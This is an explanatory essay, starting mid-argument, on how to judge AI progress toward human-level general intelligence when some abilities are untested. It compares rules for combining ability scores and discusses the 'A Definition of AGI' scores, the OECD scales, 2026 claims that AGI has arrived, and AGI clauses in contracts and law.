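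The same thing can happen with tasks. If some ten-hour tasks consist of routine steps and others depend on one difficult idea, a model may complete the first kind easily and always fail the second. Mixing the two kinds lowers the ratio. The change from 0.3 to 0.2 could therefore mean that newer models are more uneven across tasks and no better at noticing errors.

Mental abilities other than metacognition are also possible explanations. Mineault and colleagues themselves mention learning during the task, sudden insight, and returning to a problem after a break. A person who spends two days on an unfamiliar program knows it much better on the second day, so they make fewer mistakes even if they don't monitor themselves more closely. An agent whose harness discards its earlier reasoning would lose this benefit, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3.

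Another explanation doesn't involve a missing ability. Zhou and colleagues point out that a test becomes much harder if it bundles ten simple additions and requires all ten answers to be right, although the arithmetic is no more demanding. Long tasks may partly be bundles of this kind. Bundling explains why success falls with length, but not why people's success falls more slowly on the longest tasks.

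The ratios fit the idea that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, but they also fit other explanations. Testers could check the idea more directly by planting the same error midway through an agent's work and a person's work, such as a wrong spreadsheet figure that later steps rely on. They could then record who notices the error, how long that takes, and whether the repair succeeds. They could repeat the experiment with and without the agent's earlier notes to separate its ability to monitor its work from its memory.

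The ratio matters to anyone deploying an agent, whatever its cause. A model that completes half of 16-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks only when they are no longer than about three hours, and a business that can't tolerate one failure in five would have to give it even shorter tasks.

Even 16 hours is only two working days, and none of these studies followed an agent through several weeks in the same job, where it would have to remember last week's corrections and get used to particular colleagues. To find out how much the missing tests matter, researchers could give a range of agents the usual benchmarks along with tests of attention, retention and metacognition, put them to work for two months, and record how well they did. If the additional tests improved predictions of job performance, companies would have a practical reason to run them. If they didn't, the gaps in the usual benchmarks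 would matter less for that job than critics suppose.

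## Judging how close AI is to human level when some abilities are unmeasured

In 2026 a group of academics, the head of a chip company and a research firm each announced that AGI had arrived, and other experts disagreed. The two sides differ more over which abilities to count and how to combine them than over what AI systems can do.

### Five scores from one profile

Suppose a system outscores 95% of people on each of five abilities that companies routinely test, but only 30% of people on each of five that they don't. The table shows five ways to combine these percentiles.

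| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the tested abilities | (5 × 95) ÷ 5 | 95 |
| Average of all ten | (5 × 95 + 5 × 30) ÷ 10 | 62.5 |
| Geometric mean of all ten | tenth root of (95⁵ × 30⁵) | 53.4 |
| Harmonic mean of all ten | 10 ÷ (5/95 + 5/30) | 45.6 |
| Lowest ability | – | 30 |

Anyone who reports the score of 95 as a measure of general intelligence is assuming that the system is about as good at the other five abilities, or that those abilities don't matter. The first assumption would be reasonable about a person, because human abilities are correlated, but it is risky about a machine.

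In the average of all ten abilities, strengths offset weaknesses. Raising all five tested abilities from 95 to 99 adds two points to the average, and so does raising one weak ability from 30 to 50. The second improvement would probably help much more in a job that needs all ten abilities.

Using the lowest ability score as the overall score treats every ability on the list as essential. It also ignores a lot of progress. If four of the five weak abilities rose from 30 to 90, the overall score would still be 30. Adding abilities to the list can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the list. The geometric and harmonic means are compromises that penalise weak abilities without ignoring the rest. Instead of using a single number, Burnell and colleagues ask whether a system is above the median on every ability, which the system in this example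 is not.

In practice, nobody could calculate the last four scores, because the five 30s would be unknown. From the published results, a reader could conclude only that the average of all ten abilities is between 47.5 and 97.5, and that the lowest is between 0 and 95.

Averaging percentiles is also a problem because equal gaps in percentile aren't equal gaps in ability. If an ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than one. Averaging this system's abilities in standard deviations and converting the result back to a percentile gives 71 instead of 62.5.

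### Where the figure of 57% comes from

The best-known percentage for progress toward AGI comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Kevin McGrew. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score is a plain average of ten parts, so each part contributes up to 10 points, and a system with all 100 would be an AGI.

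| Part | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning are the abilities closest to what the usual benchmarks test. GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 points for these (90%), but only 21 of the 60 points for everything else (35%). Someone who had tested only those four abilities would have thought it was nearly an AGI.

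Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The tasks include summarising the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. Users can get around the weakness by putting a lot of material into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the problem, since it is expensive and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated material. A harness that saves notes might earn some of these points if the tester is judging the whole agent and not just the model.

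The total also depends on how points are divided within each part. Theory of mind is worth two points, while planning and the card-sorting task are worth one each, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Metacognition has no part of its own, although the four points for not making up facts partly depend on it. Like the other lists of abilities, the framework has no entry for transfer or cognitive growth.

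In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old. Anyone can score a newer model, because the framework describes tasks for people to grade by hand, but two graders may well give it different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading. A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to fix the total instead, with a family of averages:

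score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten parts, and *p* sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the plain average, and when *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

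The 24% partly depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero if any of its scores is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 0.1% instead would give about 31%. The measure is also very sensitive to the lowest score. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its plain average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise to more than 50%.

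Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things and happen to be close. Models have since passed 95% on those puzzles, which is little evidence of how good their long-term memory is. The objection to plain averages is still sound, and publishing the profile addresses it without having to choose *p*.

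### Asking experts where tests are missing

The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has tried to use expert judgement to assess abilities that tests don't cover. Over five years, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed nine scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The experts used available benchmarks, competitions and analyses of particular systems, and made their own estimates where this evidence was missing.

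The table shows four of the scales in the OECD report, which came out in June 2025.

| Scale | Level of AI | Systems it describes | What level 4 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Understanding people's motives and their roles in a group |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | AlphaZero, a self-taught game-playing program; recent generative models | Adapting work to its context about as well as most people can |
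| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Judging one's own knowledge on unclear problems in unfamiliar fields |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models in general | Learning step by step from the world and from others |

The experts finished these ratings in November 2024. OECD's *From PISA to AI* says that they left reasoning models such as o3 for the next edition, so the ratings predate most of the models in this debate. Some of the comments are also out of date. For example, the report says that AI lacks theory of mind, but leading models now answer the standard false-belief stories correctly.

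Each scale records the best that any AI system could do, so the profile combines the creativity of a chess and Go program with the metacognition of a chatbot. Even when the ratings were new, no single system had both. An AGI would have to reach the required level on every scale by itself.

The scales also differ in their requirements. The social interaction scale takes having a body into account, which counts against even a tactful chatbot. The experts rated learning and memory by analysing what a system's design makes possible, without measuring how much it learned.

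The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Three of the scales cover vision, handling objects and robotics, so a system without a body would fail. Level 5 for creativity requires work as good as that of the world's best creators, such as a bestselling autobiography or a fashion style that dominates the market, so most people would fail too. The OECD acknowledges that its scales are inconsistent about whether they compare AI with average people or experts.

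The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026, but a mid-2026 version of its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed none that had been revised. In May 2026 it published *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the nine scales to estimate how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

The most careful published case that AGI is already here comes from two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, argue that we should judge machines as we judge people, from increasingly demanding evidence and without one decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers:

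- basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models meet the first two tiers. They consider the third unnecessary for general intelligence, since very few people meet it. They also consider many features of human thinking inessential. They accuse some critics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" for finding a new requirement after each success.

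Some critics do choose abilities to make language models look bad, but the main untested abilities weren't chosen that way. Adams and colleagues listed memory, attention and social interaction in 2012, years before anyone could have had that motive.

Anyone who relies on the evidence in the second tier also assumes that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. A student who wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad will almost certainly remember next week what she learned today, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

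A defender of the commentary could reply that memory isn't essential either, since someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming new memories may still be highly intelligent. This is a good argument that a system with such a gap can have general intelligence. But it does little to show that the system matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities, because the person would struggle in most jobs without help. Both sides could accept the first claim and reject the second.

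In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but didn't mention that test in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

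Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, list ten things an AGI should be able to do, including laughing at the right moments in a film, learning a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. The first two are reasonable tests of a well-educated adult, and ARC-AGI-3 now covers part of the second. Hardly any well-educated adult could pass the third, so failing it doesn't show that a machine is below human level.

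Roytburg also quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who thinks that AI is clearly not at this level yet. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is weak evidence because it is a single task and the model is older than Astra.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes a middle position. Under the research firm's definition, a first-stage AGI needs to be effective only in a specific domain and under close supervision, which is an odd standard for *general* intelligence. In August 2025, the firm set three criteria: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It judges that Astra meets all three, but barely meets the first two. Today's models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. Astra's learning lasts for one session, so by the firm's own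 account it would have failed if the criteria had required learning to last until the following week.

### What a forecast of AGI predicts

Forecasts depend on the same choices. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Forrester thinks it arrived in 2026. Hassabis may have been more pessimistic about the technology, or he may just have had a harder milestone in mind.

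In 2023, DeepMind researchers proposed a set of AGI levels. A system is "competent AGI" if it does at least as well as the median *skilled* adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, and "expert AGI" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The researchers' 2025 update still put AI at "emerging AGI", one level below competent.

The word "skilled" makes a big difference to how an AI system ranks. A system that prepares company accounts better than 90% of all adults might do so better than only 20% of accountants. Todd points out that employers don't hire people at random, so the comparison with specialists is more relevant to jobs. The comparison with all adults is more useful for judging whether a machine has the abilities that people generally share.

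Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that the 2023 paper proposing the levels doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must pass to count as general, or how to establish the human skill level. Two forecasters could therefore accept the same definition but disagree about whether a system meets it.

The rule for combining abilities also affects the date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of ten abilities has an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2031. On average, eight of the ten will reach it by then. If the abilities advance independently, the chance that all ten do is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The true chance would be higher, because one breakthrough could improve several abilities at once. Still, a forecaster who requires every ability will give a much later date than one who uses the average, even if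 they agree about how fast each ability will advance.

Untested abilities also make a forecast hard to check. If nobody measures retention, people could still be arguing in 2031 about whether the forecast came true.

### Contracts and laws that mention AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on a definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is too vague for a contract because it doesn't specify which work to count or how to measure it.

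In December 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI financially. OpenAI would reach it when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum owed to its early investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a different thing. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A system could also have every human ability and earn little because its competitors had the same technology.

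In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Either decision by the panel would have been worth a great deal of money to one of the companies. A panel can weigh evidence that a formula would miss, but it would still have needed a list of abilities and a rule for combining them. For the system with five percentiles of 95 and five of 30, it could have confirmed AGI by averaging the usual tests, or rejected the claim by requiring every ability to be above the median.

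The payments no longer depend on the panel's verdict. They run until a fixed date, which is much easier to enforce than a judgement about intelligence. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run until 2032.

In Scientific American, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change how governments apply policies that mention it. Pei Wang, who works in the same field, thinks no regulation could fit all the definitions. Lawmakers who use the term should name the abilities, the tests, the group of people used for comparison, the permitted harness, and the rule for combining scores.

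People who write rules that depend on whether a company has reached AGI should decide in advance how to count a missing score, based on the purpose of each rule. If a company gets a reward for reaching AGI, it should have to demonstrate every ability, so a missing score should count as a failure. If reaching AGI triggers safety checks, counting a missing score as a failure would give the company a reason not to run the test.

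Many safety rules should be triggered by specific dangerous abilities rather than by AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can create a virus capable of causing a pandemic or carry out complex attacks on power grids. The danger from such a system depends mainly on its strongest relevant abilities, even if its weakest ones may limit its usefulness as an employee. A regulator concerned about attacks on power grids should test directly for the ability to carry them out, even in a system that scores zero for remembering last week's conversation.
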